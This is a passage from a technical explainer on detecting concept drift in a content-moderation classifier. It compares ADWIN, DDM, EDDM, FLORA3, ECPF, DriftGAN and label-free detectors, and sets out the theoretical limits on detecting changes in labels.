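The proof also has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a set of cases chosen before anyone looks at the data, but the length of ADWIN's window depends on earlier tests of the same data. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, call the original analysis incomplete for this reason and close the gap by bounding the error of every possible window at once. A stream of T cases contains fewer than T² windows, so the bound is wider but still useful.

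ADWIN has a proven error bound for its estimate rather than its alarms. The expected total distance between the estimate and the true average over all T steps grows no faster than about √(MT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of sudden changes. This holds whatever the sizes of the changes, because a large change soon leads to a cut and a change too small to detect adds little error to the estimate.

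This result is more satisfying, but it requires a much stricter detector. Komiyama and colleagues set δ to 1/T³ and use a slightly different threshold. In a stream of 100,000 posts, their version would take about 5,060 posts to detect the jump to 20% after 10,000 stable ones, compared with 180 for ADWIN with its usual settings, which the proof does not cover.

### Errors that come in bursts

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that most of the literature assumes it, although several studies have found significant dependence over time in real streams. *Learning from Data Streams* gives the electricity data as an obvious example. The original tests of DDM used the same kind of half-hourly market record.

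ADWIN's speed makes it more vulnerable to this problem than DDM is. After 1,000 stable posts, DDM needed 21 consecutive copies of one misleading post to raise an alarm. The practical version of ADWIN, with δ = 0.05 and a test after every post, needs about eight. These copies form the newer part of the window, which therefore has an average error of 100%, and the formula counts each copy as separate evidence. A platform could reduce such alarms by counting identical posts once, though this would not help with bursts of posts that are similar but not identical.

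### An average of what?

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the mean of the numbers ADWIN receives. Like DDM, it therefore misses changes in different types of error that cancel out in the overall error rate.

*When to Retrain* (2026), an empirical comparison of retraining policies, points out that proof that the error distribution has changed is neither necessary nor sufficient for retraining to be worth its cost. Retraining may not be worth the expense even when a small change is certain, but it may be worthwhile before ADWIN has enough evidence if a large change is probable.

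The theorem also holds whatever the zeros and ones represent. If the platform's managers forbid advertisements for crash diets but the reviewers keep to the old guideline, the filter and the reviewers will still agree that these posts are allowed. The error rate stays at 10%, the window continues to grow, and ADWIN estimates more and more precisely how often the filter disagrees with the old guideline.

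## Gradual and recurring drift

The delays calculated so far assume that the error rate jumps to a new level and stays there. A slow change can do as much damage as a sudden one, but a detector that compares each week with the previous one may never find it.

### This week against last week

Suppose the platform can get only 1,000 labels a week instead of 1,000 a day. The filter's error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, so it doubles within a year. At a 10% error rate, a weekly estimate has a standard error of 0.95 points, and the difference between two weekly estimates has a standard error of √2 × 0.95, or 1.34 points. If the detector raises an alarm when this week's rate exceeds last week's by three standard errors of that difference, the measured rate must rise by about 4 points in a week to trigger it, which is about 20 times the true weekly rise.

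An alarm may still occur by chance. The probability of at least one in 50 weeks is about 10%, compared with 6.5% if the error rate were constant, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of drift. The platform would need about 400,000 labels a week for a weekly rise of 0.2 points to reach the threshold.

Comparing each week with an older one is much more efficient. If the first week serves as a fixed reference, the expected gap grows by 0.2 percentage points a week and passes the threshold after about 21 weeks, when the error rate is 14.2%. DDM similarly uses its stored minimum as a reference, and ADWIN's window can reach back to before the rise began.

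*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses both sliding and fixed references. The sliding reference is the data just before each window. The fixed reference is a set of cases from before the drift, and using it also greatly reduced the computation needed.

A fixed reference also has drawbacks, because any chance error in the first week affects every later comparison. If the measured rate that week was one standard error too high, the alarm comes about five weeks late. Using ten weeks without drift as the reference would lower the threshold to about 3 points and the delay to 15 weeks, but it requires knowing that no drift occurred in those weeks.

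The reference also becomes outdated. If festival posts are harder to classify, a reference from January may cause alarms every summer. After a lasting change, the alarm recurs every week until somebody replaces the reference. But frequent replacement brings back the original problem. If a monthly report always uses the previous month as its baseline, the gap in this example stays below 1 point.

Another compromise is to let the reference window slide but leave a gap between it and the recent window. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) tested an earlier method of this kind on 18 types of change in business processes, and the method missed eight. It also tended to raise two alarms for one gradual drift, at the start and the end, and the scoring counted one of these as false. The extra alarm seems a minor fault for someone running a filter,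 since the two alarms show roughly when the change began and finished.

### EDDM: the distance between errors

Manuel Baena-García, José del Campo-Ávila and four colleagues introduced the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) in 2006 to improve on DDM's detection of gradual changes. EDDM measures how many cases lie between one error and the next, a number that shrinks as the model gets worse.

scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* gives the rule. EDDM computes the average distance, p′, and its standard deviation, s′, and stores their values at the moment when p′ + 2s′ was highest. It then compares the current sum with that maximum:

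- warning if (p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max) < 0.95
- alarm if (p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max) < 0.90

The version of EDDM described in R Documentation's *Adapted Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) method* cannot raise an alarm until at least 30 errors have occurred.

At a 10% error rate, the filter's errors are ten posts apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the mean plus two standard deviations is about 29. The alarm level is 0.90 of that, or about 26, which corresponds to an average error rate of 11.1%. The average distance is roughly the number of posts divided by the number of errors, so EDDM uses much the same information as DDM. The main difference is that DDM's threshold becomes tighter as cases accumulate, while EDDM's ratio stays at 0.90.

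The table shows how many weeks each method needs to detect the rise of 0.2 points a week, using expected values and 1,000 labels a week.

| Method | After one stable week | After 50 stable weeks |
|---|---|---|
| This week against last week | never | never |
| Fixed reference of one week | 21 | 21 |
| DDM | 17 | 13 |
| EDDM | 11 | 32 |

EDDM is the fastest to raise an alarm after a short stable period and the slowest after a long one. Its early speed comes with false alarms. After 30 errors, the average distance between errors still has a standard error of 17%, so a fall of 10% from its highest value so far can easily happen by chance. Khan and Sadaoui warn that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms. They recommend it for gradual changes at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden ones, but in this example the length of the stable period matters at least as much as the type of change.

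A platform can also do without a detector and keep retraining on a window of recent posts. Widmer and Kubat report a result by Helmbold and Long for concepts that change slightly with every case. A learner can keep its probability of error below ε if the share of cases on which successive concepts disagree is at most a constant times

ε² / (d · ln(1/ε))

where d measures how complex the possible concepts are. Halving the permitted error therefore cuts the tolerable speed of drift to less than a quarter. Continual retraining suits slow drift, but it uses up labels even when nothing changes, and the model forgets conditions that may return.

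### When an old concept returns

*Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) points out that under recurring drift, a model has to adapt to the current concept and also keep what it learned about earlier ones, so that it can use that knowledge as soon as they return. Sudden and gradual drift do not require the model to keep this earlier knowledge.

Suppose that in winter, "any snow tonight?" is usually about the weather, and reviewers allow it. In the summer festival season, dealers use "snow" to mean cocaine, and reviewers mark the same text as forbidden. If many words change like this, a plain detector raises an alarm in June, and the platform retrains the filter on summer posts. In November the errors rise again, the platform retrains on winter posts, and the cycle repeats the next June.

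All of these alarms are correct, but each time the platform has a period of extra errors, pays for new labels and discards a model it will need again in six months. Widmer and Kubat's program FLORA2 had the same problem. In their 1993 paper, they note that even if a context returned a thousand times, FLORA2 would on average need as many examples as before to relearn it.

If the change follows the calendar, the simplest solution is to give the model the date as an input. Stored models are more useful when conditions return irregularly or nobody knows what causes them.

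When a concept recurs, the benefit of reusing what was stored depends on how quickly a new model could learn the concept again. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) studies this for tabular foundation models, which classify a new case from labelled example rows supplied with it. The system can restore the rows it stored when the concept last occurred or collect new ones. Under certain conditions, and apart from a term for the first batch, the expected gain from restoring the old rows equals the area between two accuracy curves, one with the stored rows and one during relearning.

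The same calculation works for the filter. Suppose a stored model is 90% accurate as soon as summer returns, while a new one starts at 80% and improves steadily to 90% over 5,000 posts. The stored model avoids ½ × 10% × 5,000 = 250 errors. If the new model needed only 200 posts to catch up, the stored model would avoid only ten errors, which would hardly justify maintaining an archive.

### FLORA3: keeping old rules

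FLORA3, the successor to FLORA2, describes each concept with three sets of simple rules, such as "small and red". One set covers only positive examples in the current window, another only negative ones, and the third both. When the rules seem stable, FLORA3 stores the concept, unless it has already stored one with the same positive rules.

FLORA3 suspects drift when its accuracy over the last 20 cases is below 70% and falling, or when it needs too many rules to describe the positive examples. It then shortens the window by 20% and searches its store:

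1. It looks for old concepts that agree with the newest example and picks the one that best fits the positive and negative examples in the window.
2. It relearns the window's examples with the old rules as a starting point, and deletes any rule that none of them supports.
3. It compares the result with its current rules and keeps whichever describes the positive examples more concisely.

The relearning matters because a returning concept is often similar but not identical to the old one. Next summer, for example, dealers will use some new words as well as "snow".

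Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA3 on three artificial concepts about the size, colour and shape of blocks. The concept changed every 40 examples, and the cycle of three ran three times. Once concepts began to return, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2. During the first cycle, it sometimes did worse because it had no useful concept to recall and retrieved an unsuitable one. In two of the ten runs in the 1993 paper, it stored rules that were too general when the third concept first appeared, and did very badly when that concept returned.

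FLORA3 also cannot determine how many concepts exist. In the later experiments, it usually stored between four and seven concepts, and never exactly three. Noise and very slow drift made its performance less stable, so storing old concepts does not remove the difficulty with gradual change.

### Letting old and new models compete

Anderson and colleagues reduce the risk of recalling the wrong concept by always training a new model as well. Their system, the Enhanced Concept Profiling Framework (ECPF), stores whole classifiers and works with any detector that has a warning level. Once the first drift has occurred, it runs two classifiers side by side:

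1. At a warning, both classifiers stop training, and ECPF saves the incoming labelled cases in a buffer.
2. At an alarm, it stores the more accurate of the two.
3. It tests the stored classifiers on the buffer and makes a copy of the best one. It also trains a new classifier on the buffer.
4. The copy and the new classifier both learn from the cases that follow, and ECPF uses the predictions of whichever has been more accurate since the drift.

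ECPF works with a copy of an archived classifier, so the original is unchanged if that classifier turns out to be the wrong choice. To limit the size of the archive, ECPF merges classifiers that are right and wrong on the same cases at least 95% of the time, and eventually deletes those it does not reuse.

Anderson and colleagues tested ECPF on five kinds of artificial stream, each with 400 sudden drifts and concepts that returned in a fixed order. They compared it with Diversity Pool, which also reuses classifiers, and with an adaptive random forest.

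| Stream | ECPF with HDDM | Diversity Pool | Adaptive random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal | 82.2% | 65.3% | 69.9% |
| CIRCLES | 93.4% | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| LED | 72.1% | 64.3% | 61.8% |
| RandomRBF | 83.1% | 83.7% | 89.4% |
| STAGGER | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

ECPF's gains on Agrawal and LED were large, but the forest was better on two of the five streams. ECPF was not compared with a plain detector that retrains one classifier from scratch, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from recalling earlier classifiers. On eight real data sets, which did not reliably contain recurring concepts, the forest was generally the most accurate. ECPF's accuracy was within 4% of the forest's, and it ran in less than a sixth of the time.

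Reusing classifiers can also make false alarms less harmful. On CIRCLES, RDDM raised 809 alarms for the 400 drifts, yet ECPF was 95.5% accurate, close to the 95.8% it achieved when the experimenters signalled every drift after 60 cases. With HDDM, which raised only 167 alarms, accuracy was 93.4%. This does not hold for every stream. On RandomRBF, accuracy was 77.2% with MagSeed, a relative of ADWIN that raised 838 alarms, compared with 88.0% when the experimenters signalled the drifts.

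ECPF searches its archive only after an alarm. If a change is too slow to trigger an alarm, the current classifier keeps learning and loses the old concept before ECPF has stored a copy. Saving a dated copy of the filter every month would be a simple precaution.

*Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) proposes storing a compact description, or fingerprint, of each concept and comparing new data with the stored fingerprints. Recognising a returning concept is useful even if the old model isn't reused. If the platform's staff know that an alarm marks the return of last summer's slang, they can look up how they handled it then.

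### DriftGAN: recognising old inputs

ECPF needs labels to choose a stored classifier, but *DriftGAN* (Fellicious, Julka and colleagues, 2024) detects returning conditions from the inputs alone. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator predicts the next input from the preceding ones, and the discriminator assigns each input to a previously seen distribution or to a class for everything unfamiliar.

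DriftGAN signals drift when its discriminator assigns every input in a batch to the same class and that class does not represent the current distribution. If the distribution has appeared before, the system adds stored data from that earlier appearance to the training set for a separate classifier, which then needs fewer new labels. If the distribution is new, the discriminator gains another output and has to be retrained. Storage and training time therefore grow with the number of distinct distributions.

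Fellicious and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy with DriftGAN to published results for OCDD, a detector that also uses only inputs but does not recall old data. Accuracy with DriftGAN was 0.3 to 2.4 points higher on five of eight real data sets and 5.9 to 11.8 points lower on the other three. One of the five was a data set of airline flights. DriftGAN detected no drift in the 50,000 cases used from it, so recalling old data cannot explain the higher accuracy there.

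Old labels can also be wrong for new inputs that resemble the old ones. If the platform changes its policy on festival ticket sales in the spring, the summer's posts may still look like last year's. DriftGAN would then recognise the season correctly and add last year's labels to the training data, including those that follow the old policy.

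## Detectors that work without labels

DriftGAN is one of many detectors that look for drift without labels. Their main advantage is that they avoid the cost of labelling. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) gives the example of finding hate speech on Twitter, which carried about 500 million posts a day. Labelling 0.5% of them through a crowdsourcing site would have cost $50,000 a day and required 350 people. A detector without labels can also use each post as soon as it arrives, and it can use every post on the platform instead of the 1,000 that reviewers label each day.

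### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The most direct approach is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single number per post, such as its length. Let F_old(x) be the share of old posts with a value of at most x, and F_new(x) the same share for new posts. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

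D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If nothing has changed, the chance that D exceeds the following threshold is about α, where n and m are the numbers of old and new posts:

√(ln(2/α)/2) · √((n + m)/(nm))

With 1,000 posts in each window and α = 0.001, the threshold is 0.087. Suppose a program scores each post for political content, and political posts always score higher than others. When their share rises from 10% to 30%, as in the election example, D is about 0.2, so a single day's posts are enough to detect the change.

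Posts have many features, which are usually tested separately, with α divided by the number of features. With 300 features, the threshold rises only to 0.115. But Hinder and colleagues point out that separate tests miss changes in the correlations between features. For example, "candles" and "message me" might each appear as often as before, but more often in the same post.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It needs a kernel, k(x, y), which measures how similar two posts are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical posts and falls towards 0 as they differ more. Then

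MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If old and new posts have the same distribution, an old post resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the statistic is close to zero. To set a threshold, the program shuffles the posts between the two windows many times and recalculates the statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the actual split gives a larger value than nearly all the shuffled ones.

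The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of posts, and every shuffle repeats the calculation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by splitting the data into batches and comparing only matched batches. It then applies a t-test to the resulting distances, which makes the shuffles unnecessary. For 5,000 cases in 50 batches of 100, batching cuts the number of comparisons about 50-fold.

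For text, the features are usually an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a post. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftLens, which compares the embeddings in each new window with those of the training data. It also makes this comparison separately for each predicted label, which helps to show where the change is. DriftLens did better than earlier detectors in 11 of 13 tests on text, images and speech.

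### D3: a classifier as the test

Another way to compare two sets of posts is to train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does better than chance on posts it has not seen, the sets must differ. Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*, built the detector D3 on this idea:

1. D3 keeps a window of w old cases and ρw new ones.
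2. It labels the old cases 0 and the new ones 1, and trains a logistic regression to predict these labels.
3. It measures the classifier's AUC, the probability that a random new case gets a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.
4. If the AUC is at least τ, it raises an alarm and discards the old cases. Otherwise it drops the oldest ρw cases and waits for new ones.

The defaults are w = 100, ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.70, so D3 compares only ten new posts with the 100 before them. If nothing has changed and the scores are pure noise, an AUC based on so few posts has a standard error of about 0.096 and reaches 0.70 about 2% of the time. D3 repeats the test after every ten posts, so a stream of 1,000 posts a day would produce roughly two false alarms a day.

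This estimate assumes that D3 scores posts it did not train on, and Hinder and colleagues recommend cross-validation to ensure this. Cross-validation is essential for text because a logistic regression with more features than posts can perfectly separate almost any two sets of training posts.

Gözüaçık and colleagues tested D3 on eight streams against ADWIN, DDM and EDDM, all of which read labels. After each alarm, the system retrained a decision tree with labelled cases. The tree was most accurate with D3 on five streams and with ADWIN on three. This is a surprisingly good result for a detector that ignores the labels, but the comparison favoured D3. Its settings were the best overall of 175 combinations tried on the same eight streams, while the other detectors used their defaults. They also do not report how often D3 raised an alarm, which matters because the results for DDM showed that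 simply retraining often can work well on some of these streams.

Khan and Sadaoui note that D3 detects only linear changes because it uses logistic regression. If very short and very long posts replace medium-length ones, the average length may stay the same, and a logistic regression on length would then miss the change. A decision tree could detect it.

### Reading the model's outputs

A detector can also apply a two-sample test to the model's outputs, which are far fewer than its input features. Indrė Žliobaitė proposed this in *Change with Delayed Labeling: When Is It Detectable?* (2010). According to *STUDD* (2021), by Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, Žliobaitė used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and two others to compare a reference window of predicted labels or probabilities with a recent one, and found that this could detect drift. The platform could check whether the filter's probabilities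 today have the same distribution as last month's. Such a test can detect drift only if the drift changes the filter's outputs.

Sethi and Kantardzic's detector, MD3, uses only the cases about which the classifier is uncertain. Its statistic is the margin density:

margin density = number of cases in the uncertain region / number of all cases

For the filter, the uncertain region might be all posts with a predicted probability of "forbidden" between 40% and 60%. If 5% of posts usually fall in this region and 9% do so today, the change is clear because the standard error with 1,000 posts is 0.7 points. In tests on ten data sets, MD3 raised far fewer false alarms than detectors based on input features, and the classifiers performed about as well as they did with a detector that used labels for all the data. But MD3 can miss mistakes made with high confidence. If the filter gives "candles tonight,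 message me" a 99% probability of being harmless, more such posts will not increase the margin density.

PUDD also uses the model's uncertainty, but it needs labels. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, define its index as

u = 1 − f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the probability that the model gives to the true class, y. Suppose the filter classifies 900 posts correctly with 95% confidence, and later still classifies 900 correctly but with only 60% confidence. The error rate is the same, but u rises from 0.05 to 0.40 on these posts. PUDD groups the values of u into bins and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts before and after each possible split.

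Lu and colleagues prove that if all the errors fall in one bin and this histogram stays the same, the error rate also stays the same. They conclude that the index is always at least as sensitive as the error rate, but this does not follow when data are limited. When only the error rate has changed, a test spread over several bins needs more cases to find the change than a test of the error rate alone. With classifiers that kept learning, PUDD still gave the best accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons with seven older detectors.

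The index would work without labels if it used the predicted class instead of the true one. It would then be an ordinary uncertainty score, which a fixed model calculates from the input alone.

### STUDD: a second model that imitates the first

STUDD trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the deployed model, the teacher. For each new case, it records

e = 1 if the teacher and student disagree, and 0 if they agree

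and passes this stream to the Page-Hinkley test as if it were a stream of errors. The student learns to imitate the teacher on the training data, so the two are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar cases.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 streams, retraining the teacher with new labels after each alarm. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. These five streams show the range of results.

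| Stream | Never retrained | STUDD | Page-Hinkley with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, with sudden drift | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Posture | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Electricity | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Poker | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Bike | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

On eight of the 19 streams, STUDD did better than a model that was never retrained. It did equally well on nine and worse on two. On seven of the nine ties, including Bike, it used no labels beyond the first training batch, which means it never raised an alarm. This keeps labelling to a minimum, but on Bike the model remained almost useless, while a detector that used labels found changes worth adapting to.

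### Testing whether the data depend on time

All the two-sample tests above need someone to decide where the old data end and the new data begin. The equivalence between drift and dependence on time, described at the start, removes this need. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) introduced this equivalence and noted that it turns drift detection into the standard statistical problem of testing whether two variables are independent.

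A detector called DAWIDD does this with a single window of cases and their arrival times. Its statistic is

trace(K_X H K_T H)

where K_X contains the similarity of every pair of posts, K_T the similarity of their arrival times, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if similar posts tend to arrive at similar times. The program then shuffles the arrival times and recalculates, as with MMD. DAWIDD can find gradual and recurring drift as well as sudden drift, but it usually needs more data than a two-sample test with a well-chosen split.

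Hinder and colleagues call a detector universally valid if, given enough data, it is more likely to raise an alarm on any stream with drift than on any stream without it. DAWIDD meets this definition, so in principle it can detect any kind of change in the observed data. But the guarantee is weak in practice. Drift can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed amount of data is enough to detect every case. A test at the 5% level also still gives false alarms 5% of the time, however much data it receives.

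The guarantee also covers only the data the detector receives. It extends to changes in P(Y|X) if the data include labels, but with posts alone it covers only changes in the posts.

### The limit for any detector

A short calculation shows what this restriction means. Let P₀ be the distribution of everything a detector reads during some period if nothing changes, and P₁ the distribution if a particular change occurs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of possible records:

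TV(P₀, P₁) = max over sets S of |P₁(S) − P₀(S)|

Every detector, however complicated, raises an alarm for some records and not for others. The records that trigger an alarm are one such set, so

P₁(alarm) − P₀(alarm) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

The chance of detecting a change can exceed the chance of a false alarm by at most the total variation distance. The same limit applies to detectors that use random shuffles, because each is an average of detectors without random shuffles.

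The distance depends on the amount of data. For the rise in political posts from 10% to 30%, it is 0.2 for one post, 0.59 for ten independent posts and 0.99 for 100, so with 100 posts a good detector could be right almost every time.

Now suppose that reviewers learn the new meaning of "candles" on Tuesday and start marking those posts as forbidden, while people go on posting exactly as before. The posts have the same distribution on both days, so the distance between the two distributions is zero, and giving the detector more posts won't help it find the change. If it has a 1% chance of raising an alarm on Monday, it has the same chance on Tuesday.

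Monitoring predictions, uncertainty scores or a student's disagreement does not help when the distribution of posts stays the same. A fixed model calculates all of these from the post, so their distribution, and therefore the probability of an alarm, stays the same too. Without labels, a change is detectable only if it alters the distribution of the inputs, which also answers the question in Žliobaitė's title.

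The limit applies to the whole sequence of posts, not only the mix, so a detector can in principle notice if the same kinds of post start arriving in bursts. Real drift also often comes with some change in the inputs. If dealers' new slang raises the share of posts containing "candles" from 0.1% to 0.3%, the distance for a day of 1,000 posts is 0.54. But a detector can reach that limit only if it counts this particular word, and nobody knows in advance which word to count.

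Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proved the same bound for scores that estimate how likely a model is to be wrong, with a stock-ranking model as the main application. In the theorem, balanced accuracy, defined as ½(1 + detection rate − false alarm rate), is at most ½(1 + TV). Sanderink does not present the impossibility as new. In a test on images, the average score over 10,000 images detected distortions with an AUC of 0.955, but the AUC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed.

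Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar test on 1.37 million consumer loans from 2008 to 2018. A model trained on the 2008 loans predicted which borrowers would default. Four label-free measures compared the loan features, predicted scores, prediction uncertainty and model confidence in each later year with those in 2008. Solozobov then reversed between 3% and 25% of the default labels in each of the ten later years. The reversals did not change any of the four measures in any year. Solozobov says this had to happen because none of the measures uses the labels. The test therefore confirms that no labels leaked into the software, but it adds no independent evidence for the limit.

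A few labels can be enough to overcome this limit. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, which resembles STUDD but keeps updating the second model with fresh labels. CDSeer clusters recent cases, asks experts to label a sample from each cluster and applies those labels to similar cases. Experts label at most about 1% of cases. If they label a "candles" post as forbidden, the second model can learn the new meaning and begin to disagree with the filter. But the sample must include at least one such post, and spreading the labels assumes that similar posts deserve the same one.

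### Alarms for harmless changes

Detectors that monitor inputs can also signal drift when the model's accuracy hasn't changed. During a football tournament, posts about sport may double without affecting the filter's accuracy. D3 or a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would correctly detect the change in posts, but the platform would gain nothing by retraining.

With more data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises alarms over smaller shifts. When each window holds 100,000 posts instead of 1,000, the threshold falls from 0.087 to 0.009, so a shift of one percentage point triggers an alarm. Almost any two days differ by that much. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

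Many companies therefore measure the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The population stability index (PSI) divides the data into bins and compares the old share of cases in each bin, p, with the new share, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

A common rule is to treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as drift. For the rise in political posts from 10% to 30%, the PSI is 0.27. A fixed threshold avoids flagging tiny differences in large samples, but the PSI would still be 0.27 if the filter were equally accurate on political and other posts.

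In Solozobov's loan data, which had no artificial changes, the PSI for the loan features was already 0.51 in 2009, and the combined alert was at its highest level, "critical", every year from 2011 to 2018. The alert may have been partly justified, since the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 25% in 2018 and nobody retrained the model, but it could not signal any further change while it was at its maximum.

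Whether a change is harmful also depends on the model. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with two classifiers trained on different features of the same data. The same shift leaves one unaffected and makes the other fail completely. A detector that monitors only the inputs cannot distinguish these cases.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

To flag only harmful changes, a detector has to estimate their effect on the model's errors. One approach is to train a second model on old labelled cases to predict how likely the first is to be wrong. If g(x) is the predicted chance of an error on post x, the estimated error rate for N new posts is

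(1/N) · Σ g(x)

In the election example, the estimate correctly rises from 10% to 14%. If sports posts replace other posts that have the same error rate, the estimate stays at 10% and there is no alarm. Solozobov reports that Amoukou and colleagues (2024) use an error estimator of this kind to test continuously for harmful shifts.

The method assumes that the filter's error rate on each kind of post stays the same and only the mix of posts changes. It also needs old labelled examples of every kind of post that becomes common. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also try to detect model failures without labels, but the total variation bound limits any such method to failures that come with a change in the inputs. A method by Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild input shifts and aims to distinguish changes in P(Y|X) from extreme input shifts. It needs labels to recognise a change in P(Y|X)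 when the inputs stay the same.

Sanderink adds that averaging over many posts removes noise only if their scores are nearly independent. If the average correlation between two posts' scores is just 0.01, then 1,000 posts give an estimate no more precise than 91 independent ones. Such correlations are likely on a platform where people copy and answer each other, and they make the estimate much less reliable without biasing it.

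A simpler approach estimates accuracy from the filter's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted label. The filter is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 95% of the posts where it is 95% confident. A calibrated filter's expected accuracy equals its average confidence. Suppose it is 95% confident on four-fifths of posts and 70% confident on the rest. The estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the 70% group grows to two-fifths of posts, the estimate falls to 85%.

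Solozobov cites Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), who show that such estimates can come close to the true performance, but that calibration breaks down under severe drift. A change in the mix of posts can be enough to break calibration. Suppose that, among posts with 95% confidence, the filter is right on 97% of ordinary posts but only 60% of song lyrics. It is calibrated as long as lyrics make up about 5% of this group. If they rise to 25%, its accuracy on the group falls to 88%, while its confidence remains at 95%.

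Even with perfect calibration, the estimate does not detect a change in the labels. If reviewers start to forbid a kind of post that makes up 5% of the stream, and that the filter has always correctly allowed, the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. The filter's confidence does not change, so the estimated error rate stays at 10%.

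## What detectors miss even when every label arrives

If reviewers label every post promptly, a change in how they label appears in the data. A detector that monitors only the error rate can still miss it.

Suppose the filter flags song lyrics with violent words and advertisements for betting sites, and each makes up a tenth of the stream. Reviewers allow the lyrics and forbid the advertisements, so the filter makes 100 errors a day, all on lyrics. Then the government legalises online betting, and the platform rewrites its guideline and tightens its rule on violent language at the same time, so reviewers now allow the advertisements and forbid the lyrics. The filter still makes 100 errors a day, but they are now all on advertisements.

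One post in five has a new correct answer, but the error rate is still 10%. If the two kinds of post arrive in the same pattern, the stream of ones and zeros has the same distribution as before. DDM, ADWIN and any other detector that reads only this stream are no more likely to raise an alarm after the change than before it. The numbers of false flags, missed posts and posts that reviewers forbid also stay the same, so tracking each of them separately would not help.

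An exact balance like this would be a coincidence, but a rough one is nearly as hard to detect. If the new errors outnumbered the old ones by ten a day, the error rate would rise only to 11%, which DDM could take a month to detect.

Counting errors by topic would nevertheless reveal the change, because the error rate on betting advertisements jumps from 0% to 100% overnight. The jump is hidden in the overall error rate, which combines all the topics.

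### Why no detector finds every real drift

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, examine whether a better detector could find real drift in any stream. As noted at the start, real drift is absent when the date does not help to predict the label of a given post:

P(Y | X, T) = P(Y | X)

Testing whether the label of a given post depends on the date is harder than testing whether posts and labels together do. Given the labels, a universally valid detector such as DAWIDD could eventually find the change in the betting example, but it would also raise an alarm if people simply posted about different things. Showing that a given post's label depends on the date requires the same post on two dates, and most texts never recur exactly. A test therefore has to treat similar posts as if they were the same, without knowing how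 similar they need to be.

Hinder and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that no general test for real drift can work when the inputs are continuous. A test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time on every stream without real drift also detects any particular real drift at most 5% of the time. A useful test therefore has to make assumptions about the data.

Most detectors rely on a model and assume that when P(Y|X) changes, the best model or its error rate changes too. This assumption can fail even in a very simple case. Suppose a program gives six equally common kinds of post risk scores from 1 to 6, and a filter can only choose the score above which it flags posts.

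| Risk score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | forbidden | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| New label | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Best filter, before and after | allow | allow | allow | flag | flag | flag |

In both periods, the best threshold lies between 3 and 4, and the filter is wrong on one kind of post out of six. Retraining could have reduced the errors in the betting example, but here it would not help unless the platform also switched to a more flexible kind of model.

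Hinder and colleagues prove that every class of models with limited complexity has this problem. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points in a plane, d is 3. The proof works by counting:

1. There are 2^m ways to label m posts as allowed or forbidden.
2. By a result called Sauer's lemma, the models in the class can produce at most (em/d)^d of these labellings, where e is about 2.718.
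3. The best model for a labelling makes between 0 and m errors, so there are at most (em/d)^d · (m + 1) combinations of best model and number of errors.
4. As m grows, 2^m eventually exceeds this number. Two different labellings must then share the same best model and the same number of errors.

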